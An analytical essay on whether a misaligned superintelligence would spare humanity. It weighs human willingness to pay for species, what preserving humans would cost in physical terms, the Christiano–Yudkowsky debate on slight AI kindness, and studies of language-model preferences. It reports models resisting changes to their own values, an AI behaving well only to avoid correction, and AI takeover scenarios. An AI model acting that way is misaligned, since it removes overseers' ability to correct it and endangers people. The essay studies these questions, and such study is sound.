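People might also keep a rough mental budget for good causes, or for the environment, and offer a convenient part of it whenever someone asks. This would explain why answers about single species add up to impossible totals. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) compared such explanations in 11 experiments. The results were generally inconsistent with fixed budgets, with warm feelings from taking part, and with people thinking of the payment as a contribution. The results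 did fit an explanation based on prominence, in which people focus on a good's most noticeable feature, such as its type, and give little weight to its quantity.

Some respondents may have had a sensible reason for ignoring the number of birds, in which case their answers were not mistakes, as all these explanations assume. The questionnaire told them that the ponds killed at most about 2 percent of the flyway's waterfowl, so anyone who mainly wanted wild ducks to go on existing had no reason to think that even the largest number of deaths threatened the ducks' survival. The percentages also made the difference between the versions look small. Every version proposed the same remedy, a law requiring nets over the ponds. Someone who thought companies should not leave deadly ponds uncovered might have been willing to pay for that law however many birds it saved.

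This explanation defends the respondents' reasoning, but it doesn't turn their answers into a price per bird. It implies that they were paying for a principle and treated the number of deaths mostly as a sign that the problem was real.

### Do better surveys fix the problem?

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for rules on oil spill damages, appointed a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates in economics Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to decide whether courts could rely on contingent valuation. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) concluded that surveys meeting strict conditions could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point. The panel recommended asking yes-or-no questions in the form of a vote, and it would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers showed "inadequate responsiveness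 to the scope of the environmental insult". Desvousges credits the bird study with helping to persuade the panel to require a test of this responsiveness.

Richard Carson, an economist who led a rival survey about the *Exxon Valdez* for the State of Alaska, doubts that scope insensitivity is typical of the method. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys* he reviews tests that gave separate groups different amounts of the same good, and finds that in most of them people would pay more for the larger amount. He notes that oil and chemical companies sponsored much of the criticism. Both sides had clients with a lot of money at stake, so the sponsorship is a reason to examine the bird study carefully but not to dismiss it.

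Carson's own survey shows what defenders of the method consider good practice. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes asking a national sample of American households to value a plan to prevent another such spill. The bird study instead surveyed shoppers, who filled in a booklet in about ten minutes. They had probably never thought about waste-oil ponds, and they had little reason to take the numbers seriously.

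Boyle himself came to think that the design made the question hard for respondents. Shoppers can compare a small box with a large one, but each respondent in the bird study saw only one number, and it is hard to know whether 20,000 dead birds is many or few without something to compare it with. Researchers have therefore moved toward choice experiments, in which each person sees several options with different prices and results. Boyle cites a comparison by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which people were more sensitive to quantity in a choice experiment than in a standard contingent valuation survey. He adds that sensitivity to scope remains difficult to show in contingent valuation.

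Patterns across surveys are also evidence that willingness to pay depends at least partly on how much a species' population would change. Richardson and Loomis include the size of this change among the influences on willingness to pay. This evidence is weaker than a randomized test, because surveys about large changes may also involve different animals or ways of asking for payment.

A survey can pass a scope test even if the amount people offer per animal is far from constant. The usual test requires only that people offer more for the larger good, by a statistically significant margin. If the respondents asked about 200,000 birds had offered $160, double the amount offered for 2,000, the survey would have passed, even though the offer per bird would have been 50 times lower.

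Economists have been arguing for more than a decade about how sensitive survey answers must be to the scope of what is being valued. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train proposed stricter criteria. Under one test they favor, called adding up, the amount people would pay for a whole program should equal what they would pay for one part, plus what they would pay for the rest once they had that part. The test accounts for the money they have already spent, so a limited income can't explain a failure. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues dispute these criteria in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016).

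The dispute over the details of the adding-up test has continued. Whitehead (2024) admits one mistake in an earlier criticism of Desvousges, Mathews and Train, but says correcting it doesn't change his conclusions. They accuse him of 11 other mistakes, most of which he defends as standard practice. Much of this matters more to a court setting damages than to a general account of human motives. Even the method's defenders don't claim that people value 100 birds 100 times as much as one.

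The evidence is strongest for the weaker conclusion that much human concern for species resembles a roughly fixed payment for a cause rather than a price per life. People pay more when they like the animal or when the species is in greater danger, and they often pay somewhat more when a good survey helps them compare a large benefit with a small one. But the amount rises far more slowly than the number of animals. A few hundred surviving gorillas can therefore attract as much concern as a population many times larger, and saving a hundred times as many animals won't necessarily attract anything close to a hundred times the support.

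## What preserving humanity would cost a superintelligence

The argument's second premise is that preserving humanity would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. That share is probably many thousands of times smaller than the few thousandths of a percent of world output that a full program for threatened species would need. The case rests partly on physics, such as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and partly on guesses about how fast an AI's industry would grow and how long it would have to wait for people to get out of the way.

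The resources needed also depend on what the AI preserves. If its concern resembled the roughly fixed payments that people offer for a cause, it might settle for a version of humanity's survival that takes few resources, so estimates should cover such versions too.

### Sunlight and food

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. This is the area of Earth's disc, which has a radius of 6,400 kilometers, divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometers, Earth's distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky treats this fraction as what a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, and he bases his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 on it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies, uses 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's output. At that output, Earth receives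 about 170,000 terawatts (trillion watts).

People could live on much less. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement, that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies therefore use about 800 gigawatts, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output and about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

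The multiplication is right, but the result is too low because people can't use sunlight directly as food. A productive crop turns perhaps 1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food, which would raise the requirement to 80 terawatts. Farming today uses far more because many fields lie bare for months, plants put much of their growth into stalks and roots, and livestock eat part of the harvest. The world's cropland covers about 15 million square kilometers and receives around 3,000 terawatts of sunlight, averaged over the day and the year. People also use about 20 terawatts of fuel and electricity for heating, transport, industry and other purposes.

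A realistic requirement is thus between 100 terawatts, for people living on very efficient farms, and 3,000 terawatts, for present-day agriculture. This is 100 to 4,000 times the original 800 gigawatts. The figures are rough, but even the higher one is only eight trillionths of the Sun's output, well below the share that Earth intercepts.

### Sharing the Sun with a Dyson swarm

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. The If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that objects closer to the Sun orbit faster, so a hole in a swarm inside Earth's orbit would soon drift out of line. At Mercury's distance, the hole would circle the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year. The AI could instead have each collector turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. Yudkowsky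 and Soares think an arrangement like this is probably possible but would take effort.

The gap would also let out more light than Earth receives. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion counts only the light heading for Earth, but the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, and every part of its face emits light in all directions. For someone on Earth to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometers. By simple geometry, 14 millionths of the Sun's light would escape through it, and nearly all of that would miss Earth.

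Fourteen millionths is more than the roughly nine millionths of world output that humans spend on species programs. An AI confined to the solar system could avoid most of the loss by catching the stray light with a second set of collectors farther out. It could instead close the gap and light Earth with mirrors or lamps. Lighting Earth would therefore take one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output with a well-designed swarm and tens of thousands of times more with a crude one.

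Heat is a harder problem, because nearly all the sunlight an AI captures ends up as heat, whatever the AI does with it, and the swarm must radiate that heat away as infrared. A swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated evenly would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as the Sun now sends in light. Earth might then stay warm in the dark instead of freezing, as Soares expects, though no crops could grow. If the AI also left a gap for sunlight, Earth would receive nearly twice as much energy as it does today. A basic energy balance calculation suggests that this would warm the planet by about 50 degrees Celsius, even before climate feedbacks amplified the warming.

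In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, the solar energy researcher Ian Marius Peters (2025) modeled a sphere of solar cells around the Sun. He found that only a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could both stay cool enough for the cells to work well and allow life on Earth to continue. Earth would still receive full sunlight, but the sphere's warm surface would also radiate at it from every side, so Peters concluded that people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. According to Mark Thompson's Universe Today article *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees. pv magazine, which interviewed Peters, reported that such a sphere would not endanger life. The two accounts are compatible if pv magazine's assumes that the temperature would be controlled.

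Peters also describes a partial sphere that would do little harm. Its panels would orbit at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun and cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine. They would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of the mass of Mercury. They would yield 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees.

An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy would give up 96 percent of it if it protected Earth by building only a partial swarm. It could instead build the full swarm, which would unavoidably give off waste heat, and either aim that heat away from Earth or shade the planet from it. This would presumably mean giving up far less, but how much is a guess.

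### The cost of waiting

A superintelligence that spared humans would probably lose less from leaving them sunlight than from any delay in spreading through space. If sparing them made it start later, more galaxies would be permanently out of its reach.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but none beyond that. A signal that leaves a year later follows the same path but misses the first year of travel, so it falls one light-year short, measured in today's distances.

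The radius of the reachable region shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by one part in 5.5 billion. An AI that waited five and a half years would lose a billionth of the reachable universe. It would also lose the fuel that stars burned in the meantime, but the share of its fuel that a star like the Sun burns each year is less than a tenth of the share of volume lost.

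This physical calculation depends on a cosmological model. Ord assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model predicts, but he warns that some evidence casts doubt on this. If the acceleration faded, a superintelligence would lose less by waiting.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.13 billion bright galaxies. At the same rate of loss, each year of delay would put about three-quarters of a galaxy out of reach. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives a similar estimate of one galaxy every few years.

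The speed of the probes matters far more than a few years' delay. Probes could reach only 762 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light, and 116 million at half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg chose these speeds because a probe must carry enough fuel to stop when it arrives. They pair half the speed of light with fission rockets, 80 percent with fusion, and a higher speed with antimatter. An AI limited to fusion would lose more than four-fifths of the galaxies it could have reached with antimatter, far more than the few it would lose by sparing humans.

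They would still be worth vastly more than the energy that humans need. With about 250 billion stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way, the AI loses roughly 190 billion stars for each year of delay, or about 6,000 per second. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates that giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources in the long term, which he regards as negligible compared with the loss from delay.

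Leaving Earth its sunlight would barely delay a superintelligence's expansion to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching small fusion-powered probes at every galaxy they could reach would use about six hours of the Sun's output, even after large losses in conversion. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of that output, so sparing it would lengthen the six hours by ten microseconds. If each probe had to carry 500 tons of machinery instead of 30 grams, the launch would take 11,400 years, and sparing Earth's light would add less than three minutes.

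### What each kind of survival would cost

The delay that would set the AI back most comes earlier, while it is building its industry. The length of that delay depends on what the AI tries to save. Greenblatt's estimates cover the period after AIs have secured power, so they exclude any advantage the AIs might have gained by killing people during a takeover. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his figures for delay are best read as informed guesses.

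Leaving Earth intact would delay the AI the most, because it would have to do more of its building elsewhere in the solar system and avoid wrecking the climate. Greenblatt thinks the delay would be less than three years, and probably less than one. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans would have more reason to choose this option. One commenter on his post pointed out that saving them any other way would require untangling whole ecosystems.

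Keeping people alive in shelters would delay an AI less. It could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build the shelters, pause to move people in, and then resume expanding, even if its industry boiled the oceans outside. Greenblatt guesses that the pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI could improve the shelters as it grew richer.

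The AI might use even fewer resources if it scanned people's brains and kept only uploads, which are working computer emulations of particular brains. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain and calculate that a diamond that encodes ones and zeros as two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, 8 billion brains would fit in about 130 grams, compared with about 7 kilograms at the density of DNA. These storage densities are physically possible, but it is a guess that 100 terabytes would be enough to capture a person.

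Greenblatt originally suggested that preserving people as uploads might take about a trillionth of all resources, or less. A trillionth is equivalent to a two-day delay, which isn't long to find and scan everyone on Earth. When a commenter questioned the gap between his estimates for uploads and living bodies, Greenblatt replied that most of the loss in both cases came from the time needed to round people up, and that the two delays seemed comparable. On that view, uploading saves an AI much less than his original figures imply.

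An AI that kept only records of people would not need to round anyone up. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans to raise the first generation. A copy of every living person's genome would weigh a fraction of a gram in DNA. Nesov does not estimate the total resources required, but the plan would involve almost no delay. Whether uploads or records would count as humanity's survival is a separate question.

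The table combines Greenblatt's guesses with the yearly loss worked out from Ord's limit.

| What the AI keeps | Delay (guess) | Share of reachable universe lost in that time (physics, if the delay is right) | Greenblatt's own guess at the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth intact | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under 0.55 billionths, probably under 0.18 | Probably under 1 billionth |
| People in shelters | Very likely under 1 year, probably under 1 month | Under 0.18 billionths, probably under 0.015 | Probably well under 1 billionth |
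| Uploads only | Comparable to shelters | Comparable to shelters | About 0.001 billionths, possibly less |
| Genetic and cultural records | Almost none | Almost none | No figure |

The calculation supports Greenblatt's claim that even leaving Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's resources. The share would still be small if his guesses were far off. If leaving Earth intact took 30 years instead of three, the share would be between five and six billionths, thousands of times smaller than the share humans would need to spend to help every known threatened species.

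A superintelligence might also need to guard the humans it preserved so that they couldn't build a rival. Nesov includes this in his low estimate of the resources needed. He imagines that humanity might have no direct access to the physical world in the future, and so could do no damage outside its own small allotment. That would keep resource use low, but people would live much more confined lives than the phrase "Earth left intact" suggests.

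### When Earth is all the AI has

All these shares are small because they are measured against the resources of billions of galaxies that the AI doesn't yet have. It would decide whether to preserve humanity while most of its machines were still on Earth. The 100 to 3,000 terawatts that people need would be between 0.06 and 1.7 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet. Even the lower figure, 600 millionths, is more than ten times the share of world output that a full program for threatened species would take. Leaving Earth intact could mean giving up most of the resources within the AI's immediate reach.

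Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this early period, pointing out in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that an AI would start on a planet with oceans it could boil to cool its computers and matter it could turn into probes. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly objected that building the first collectors out of Earth might be much faster than starting from the Moon and then Mercury, where some delays would be harder to avoid.

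The long-run effect of an early sacrifice depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. If industry doubles at regular intervals, an AI that gives up half its starting resources reaches any later size one doubling period later than it otherwise would. If it gives up a share *s*, the delay is log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) doubling periods. A large initial sacrifice can therefore cause only a short delay if each doubling is quick.

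Armstrong and Sandberg imagine automated machines dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, beginning with one square kilometer of solar panels. The machines take five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors, which then supply the power to mine more. They finish dismantling the planet after 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. Growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so each takes about seven months on average.

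At that rate, leaving humans 1.7 percent of the starting resources would delay the AI by about five days. Starting with only a thousandth of the resources it could have had would delay it by ten doublings, or nearly six years, and it would lose about a billionth of the reachable universe. Even if using Earth would have let the AI skip the whole 31 years, it would lose less than six billionths by sparing the planet. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how fast a superintelligence could build, but they show why a sacrifice that looks enormous at first can end up being a tiny share of the total.

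An AI could also spare Earth and still use it. If energy use rose to a hundred times what people use today, with the extra energy coming from fusion or from collectors in space, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 3 degrees, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That would do serious damage, but it suggests that an AI could build a great deal of industry on Earth before it had to choose between moving the rest into space and making the surface uninhabitable. This makes Greenblatt's guess of under three years more plausible.

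These losses are small only if the AI is patient, meaning that it values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it, and we can't infer from physics how patient an AI would be. If an AI valued resources 1 percent less for every year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by more than 0.08 percent.

### A small share of an enormous total

A billionth of the reachable universe is about four galaxies. One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that even a single galaxy, with its hundred billion stars, would be extremely useful to an AI. Greenblatt agreed that the amount is very large in absolute terms. They disagreed about whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would consider the share of resources it gave up or the absolute amount, which depends more on the AI's motives than on the quantity of resources involved.

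Another commenter estimated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping a person alive. He assumed that advanced technology could eventually perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second with each kilogram of matter, and that a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that much matter to live in minimal comfort. Turned into computers, those 8,000 kilograms could perform about 10³⁹ operations each second. By his estimate, all the world's existing computers would need around 3 billion years to perform that many. He concluded that no misaligned AI would keep humans alive in their bodies.

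The multiplication is correct, but 10³⁵ is a rough estimate of what future engineers might achieve. On the commenter's own figures, one kilogram would do about ten trillion times as much computation as all of today's computers combined. The comparison with today's computers is also misleading, because an AI with such technology could use it on all its other matter too. Better technology increases the amount of computation a human body displaces, but not its share of the AI's total. On his assumptions, 8 billion people would need 64 billion tonnes of matter, about one five-billionth of Mercury's mass.

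## Whether an AI would have slight concern for humans

The argument's third premise is that a misaligned superintelligence would probably have at least a very weak preference for keeping humanity alive. That might be enough, because doing so would take so little of its resources. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an index page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI is unlikely to care about humans "even a small amount". Christiano made the main case against their confidence in a 2023 exchange with Soares.

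### Christiano's argument

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want. He also suggests picturing a mind as an economy of many smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind.

He starts from an estimate that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to conserving other species. As he reads them, Soares and Yudkowsky are highly confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to preserving humanity, although the one known example of a highly intelligent species suggests otherwise.

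He then considers the motives that make up a mind. Humans have many different ones. A woman may care about her children, her garden, a football club and a river she has never seen. If an AI's motives were as numerous and varied, each would be another chance for it to be slightly kind, provided the motives arose independently. Suppose a mind has a trillion equally weighted motives, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²), or about 63 percent. If they share an origin and are either all kind or all unkind, the chance is one in a trillion.

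Nobody knows how many independent motives an AI would have or how likely each is to be kind, so this calculation can't give the real probability. It does show how a mind could have almost no interest in humans and still probably contain a trillionth of kindness. But Christiano's figure for humans also reflects variety between people, and the AIs that took over might lack that variety if they were all copies of one model. In that case a single person would be a better comparison, and that person might not be kind in this sense at all.

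Selection would do little to remove such a small amount of kindness. An AI that devoted a trillionth of its effort to helping weak agents would score almost exactly the same in training as one that devoted none. Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on inductive biases, a training process's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that score equally well. Researchers know little about how these biases shape motives, so he thinks it is unjustified to be nearly certain either way.

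This conclusion is weaker than the third premise, because slight concern could be improbable even if it is far from impossible. In Soares's restatement, Christiano's reasoning starts from roughly even odds because humans, the one known case, turned out kind. On this reasoning, facts peculiar to humans might lower the odds to one in ten, but not to one in a thousand. Most of the objections are arguments for lower odds.

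### Objections to relying on the human example

Humans' reason for asking whether AIs will be kind doesn't have to depend on humans being kind themselves. Any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, however kind or unkind the species was. Without this reason, Christiano might seem to be asking about kindness only because he noticed that humans are kind. He agrees that it would be a mistake to predict that AIs will like art because humans do.

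Another objection is that human kindness is a misfiring of care for relatives. For example, an instinct to protect babies might make people protective of seal pups, but an AI has no offspring to care for. Christiano replies that AIs might become kind in another way, because developers select them for doing things people like and for appearing kind. He sees no reason to think this selection is less likely to produce real kindness than care for relatives was. If anything, he thinks humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AIs do.

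A related theory is that a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, so evolution could produce only a crude, general tendency to care. Christiano points out that people easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet still care slightly about weak strangers. Machine learning also produces crude solutions, and he has seen no persuasive argument that these are less likely than evolution's to include kindness. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to know that AIs will be unkind, but it gives no reason to expect evolution and machine learning to have similar results.

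Critics also say that kindness is one arbitrary goal among countless others, and that a single example does little to change this. Christiano thinks the example should count for more than a poorly grounded guess about which minds are common. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that only one intelligent species in a trillion is kind, and gives a 0.1 percent chance that half are. If the only species they can examine turns out to be kind, then by Bayes' rule the second theory becomes about 500 million times as likely as the first.

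This calculation refutes the claim that kindness is extremely rare in every type of mind, but not the theory that kindness is common in social animals and absent from trained AIs, because that theory also predicts kind humans. The disagreement therefore depends on whether what made humans kind has a counterpart in AI.

### Yudkowsky's list of causes

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to historical contingencies, about ten by Christiano's count. In his account, humans needed to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track favors and kinship exactly, so they relied on a general friendliness instead. People living nearby were usually allies. Humans understood one another through empathy, using their own feelings to model other people's. Religion and belief in an objective morality developed for reasons that might not have applied elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects few alien species and practically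 no AIs to follow a similar path.

Christiano draws almost the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other species would presumably have had accidents of their own. Kindness would also vary less between species if it came from many independent causes. With ten equal causes, it would vary about a third as much, relative to the average, as with one.

Whether this reply works depends on how the causes combine. If each of the ten had an independent, even chance of occurring, only one species in 1,024 would be kind if kindness required all of them, but all except one in 1,024 would be kind if any one were enough. Yudkowsky's list looks closer to the second case, since empathy could produce some kindness in a species that never traded favors.

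The reply is more convincing for aliens than for AIs, because the ten causes may all be absent in an AI. One reader of the exchange concluded that kind aliens were somewhat more likely than they had thought, but that kind AIs were still unlikely. Christiano therefore lists separate causes for AIs. They learn in an environment where being kind to humans is a good strategy, they learn to imitate humans known for kindness, and the people around them strongly expect them to appear kind.

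Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce goals that only loosely resemble kindness. He usually compares this to human tastes in food, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky's book with Soares. Evolution favored organisms that survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos. Selecting AIs for helpfulness could likewise leave them with strange goals that become dangerous in a new environment. Christiano answers that human kindness has lasted into modern life, even though he thinks the pressures that produced it were weaker than those on AIs.

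### Training after an AI becomes intelligent

Christiano finds one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still poor at reasoning. Someone who can't work out the long-run benefit of helping a neighbor will do better if he likes the neighbor. Once people could work out the benefit, the liking was often unnecessary, but evolution hasn't had long to remove it. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI after it can reason well. A model that worked out when kindness would improve its score could do as well as one that valued kindness for its own sake, and better on tasks where kindness got in the way.

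Christiano accepts that enough training on tasks where kindness significantly hurts performance would eventually remove it, but he doubts that other training would. Kindness doesn't make a model worse at solving math problems, and training can't easily remove a tendency that never affects the score.

This answer explains how small amounts of kindness could survive once they exist, but not how they would arise. If a model could reason about what its trainers wanted before it developed motives to be kind, it might never need those motives. One commenter expects this to happen, and thinks an AI could become capable of taking over before it valued kindness at all, even if it behaved kindly and researchers could find an accurate concept of kindness in its network. Competition between AIs after a takeover might also gradually remove small preferences.

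### Learning from human writing

Modern training gives AIs a connection to human values that neither evolved aliens nor the AIs of older thought experiments would have. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train a network to predict the next word in enormous amounts of mostly human-written text. They then reward it for answers that people find helpful and harmless, and for success at tasks such as programming.

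Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, compared natural selection with the training of language models in a December 2025 talk on how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. Natural selection acted on creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not want fitness directly. A language model probably has concepts of goodness and badness by the time developers start rewarding good behavior, and its preferences can form around them.

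Carlsmith also points out that developers have had little trouble producing reasonable assistants. He complains that some people became more pessimistic when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved bizarrely, but did not become more optimistic when later chatbots behaved well.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives. Small changes to a picture of a gorilla can make an image classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. In one OpenAI experiment, a model deciding whether to cheat wrote private reasoning full of phrases such as "they parted illusions". In other experiments, models trained to write bad code began to behave badly in general, as if they had inferred what sort of person would write it. Carlsmith calls this result weird but notes that it depends heavily on human ideas of character. He thinks researchers can study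 empirically how human-like AIs are.

If AIs take after humans, their kindness might be close to human levels. One commenter expects a model trained only to predict text to show about the same range of kindness as is found in books and on the internet. Training it to be helpful would probably raise the level, while training it toward other objectives could lower it. An AI that started near this level would have to lose nearly all its concern to end up below a trillionth.

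Others find this resemblance alarming. Another commenter pointed out that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of people with ordinary views went along with each. People's kindness depends heavily on whom they count as part of their group, and many have shown none to outsiders. An AI that had learned to imitate any human could imitate one who would let everyone else die.

This is a good reason not to assume that a human-like AI would be kind, but it doesn't make a share below a trillionth likely. A mixture of human characters would include some that are kind. The danger is greater if the AI settles on a single character, because humanity's fate would then depend on which one.

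Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that values pass from text to AI so easily. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they grant that training data contains the idea of free people getting what they want. Humans do pick up odd preferences from ideas they come across. The book has a story about aliens who care intensely about the number of stones in a nest, and they predict that some reader will carry 41 stones indoors to prove a point. But they suspect this tendency is a human quirk related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry. They add that an AI that absorbed preferences indiscriminately would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, they predict that an AI's preferences will be related to human ones only in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way".

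They also deny that good behavior shows how much an AI cares. A model that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because many motives can produce the same conduct while its options are limited. Even if an AI developed some real concern for humans, they mostly expect it to lose that concern when it began to reflect on and modify itself.

Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI development. AI developers can pause the process, examine the results, devise clever tests and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. Companies also have to build useful products and obey the law. These differences make developers more likely to give an AI the goals they intend. They are less informative about an AI that has taken over, since by then the precautions have failed.

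Whether a misaligned AI would have slight concern for humans depends heavily on how its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. It might have learned a distorted version of those goals, such as an exaggerated desire for satisfied customers, which could easily include some regard for people. Or it might have acquired an unrelated goal and behaved well only to avoid being corrected, in which case its good behavior would not be evidence of concern. Several commenters attribute the whole dispute to this difference, because they think Christiano mostly imagines distorted versions of human aims while Soares and Yudkowsky mostly imagine unrelated goals.

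### What current models say they prefer

Researchers can at least ask today's models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and made them choose one each time.

The team then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much a model values it, with an average *μ* and a spread *σ* to allow for inconsistent answers. They set the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* at Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average, the model is equally likely to choose either. If the averages differ by the combined spread, √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²), it chooses the outcome with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

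Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of options formed a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. The team worked out these exchange rates from many separate choices and warns that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

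A model that values some lives too little is not impartial, but it is not indifferent to those lives either. Larger models also tended to show preferences against outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, and stronger preferences than smaller models against changes to their own values. Resistance to such changes could help preserve a slight concern for humans, or make bad values harder to correct.

Later work suggests that the exact exchange rates mean little. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, but also had them make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings of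 animals, human lives and the model's own preservation were among the least stable.

In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues mention a similar finding in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

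A factor of 2.47 is far smaller than the factor of a million that separates Christiano's estimate for humans from a trillionth. The stable overall ranking matters more for his argument, because models consistently value saving a life above receiving money. But the shifts make it harder to claim that a model has one fixed set of values that a more powerful successor would carry out.

The variety of values that models express is also weaker support for Christiano's argument than it might seem. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations* reports that Anthropic identified 3,307 distinct values in what its chatbot wrote, from "strategic thinking" to "filial piety". A chatbot that helps one person with a business plan and another with a letter to her father will express different values because its users need different things. Christiano's argument requires thousands of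 independent motives, and a count of expressed values doesn't show that a model has more than one.

### Whether the preferences affect behavior

Slight concern would save humans only if the AI acted on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences motivate models. They first worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, such as saving lives in one country rather than another. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, each time saying that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition.

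Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared 8,400 pairs of entries. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. No model did reliably better on any task. The models could have tried harder, because entries written after an explicit plea for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The sponsor did affect their work. When the money would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

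Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in such choices are not evidence of motivation elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't work like goals it pursues whenever it can. It doesn't rule out slight concern, because a model might still spare people when given a direct choice, even if the prospect of helping them never improved its essays. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from a model's choices of action described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did.

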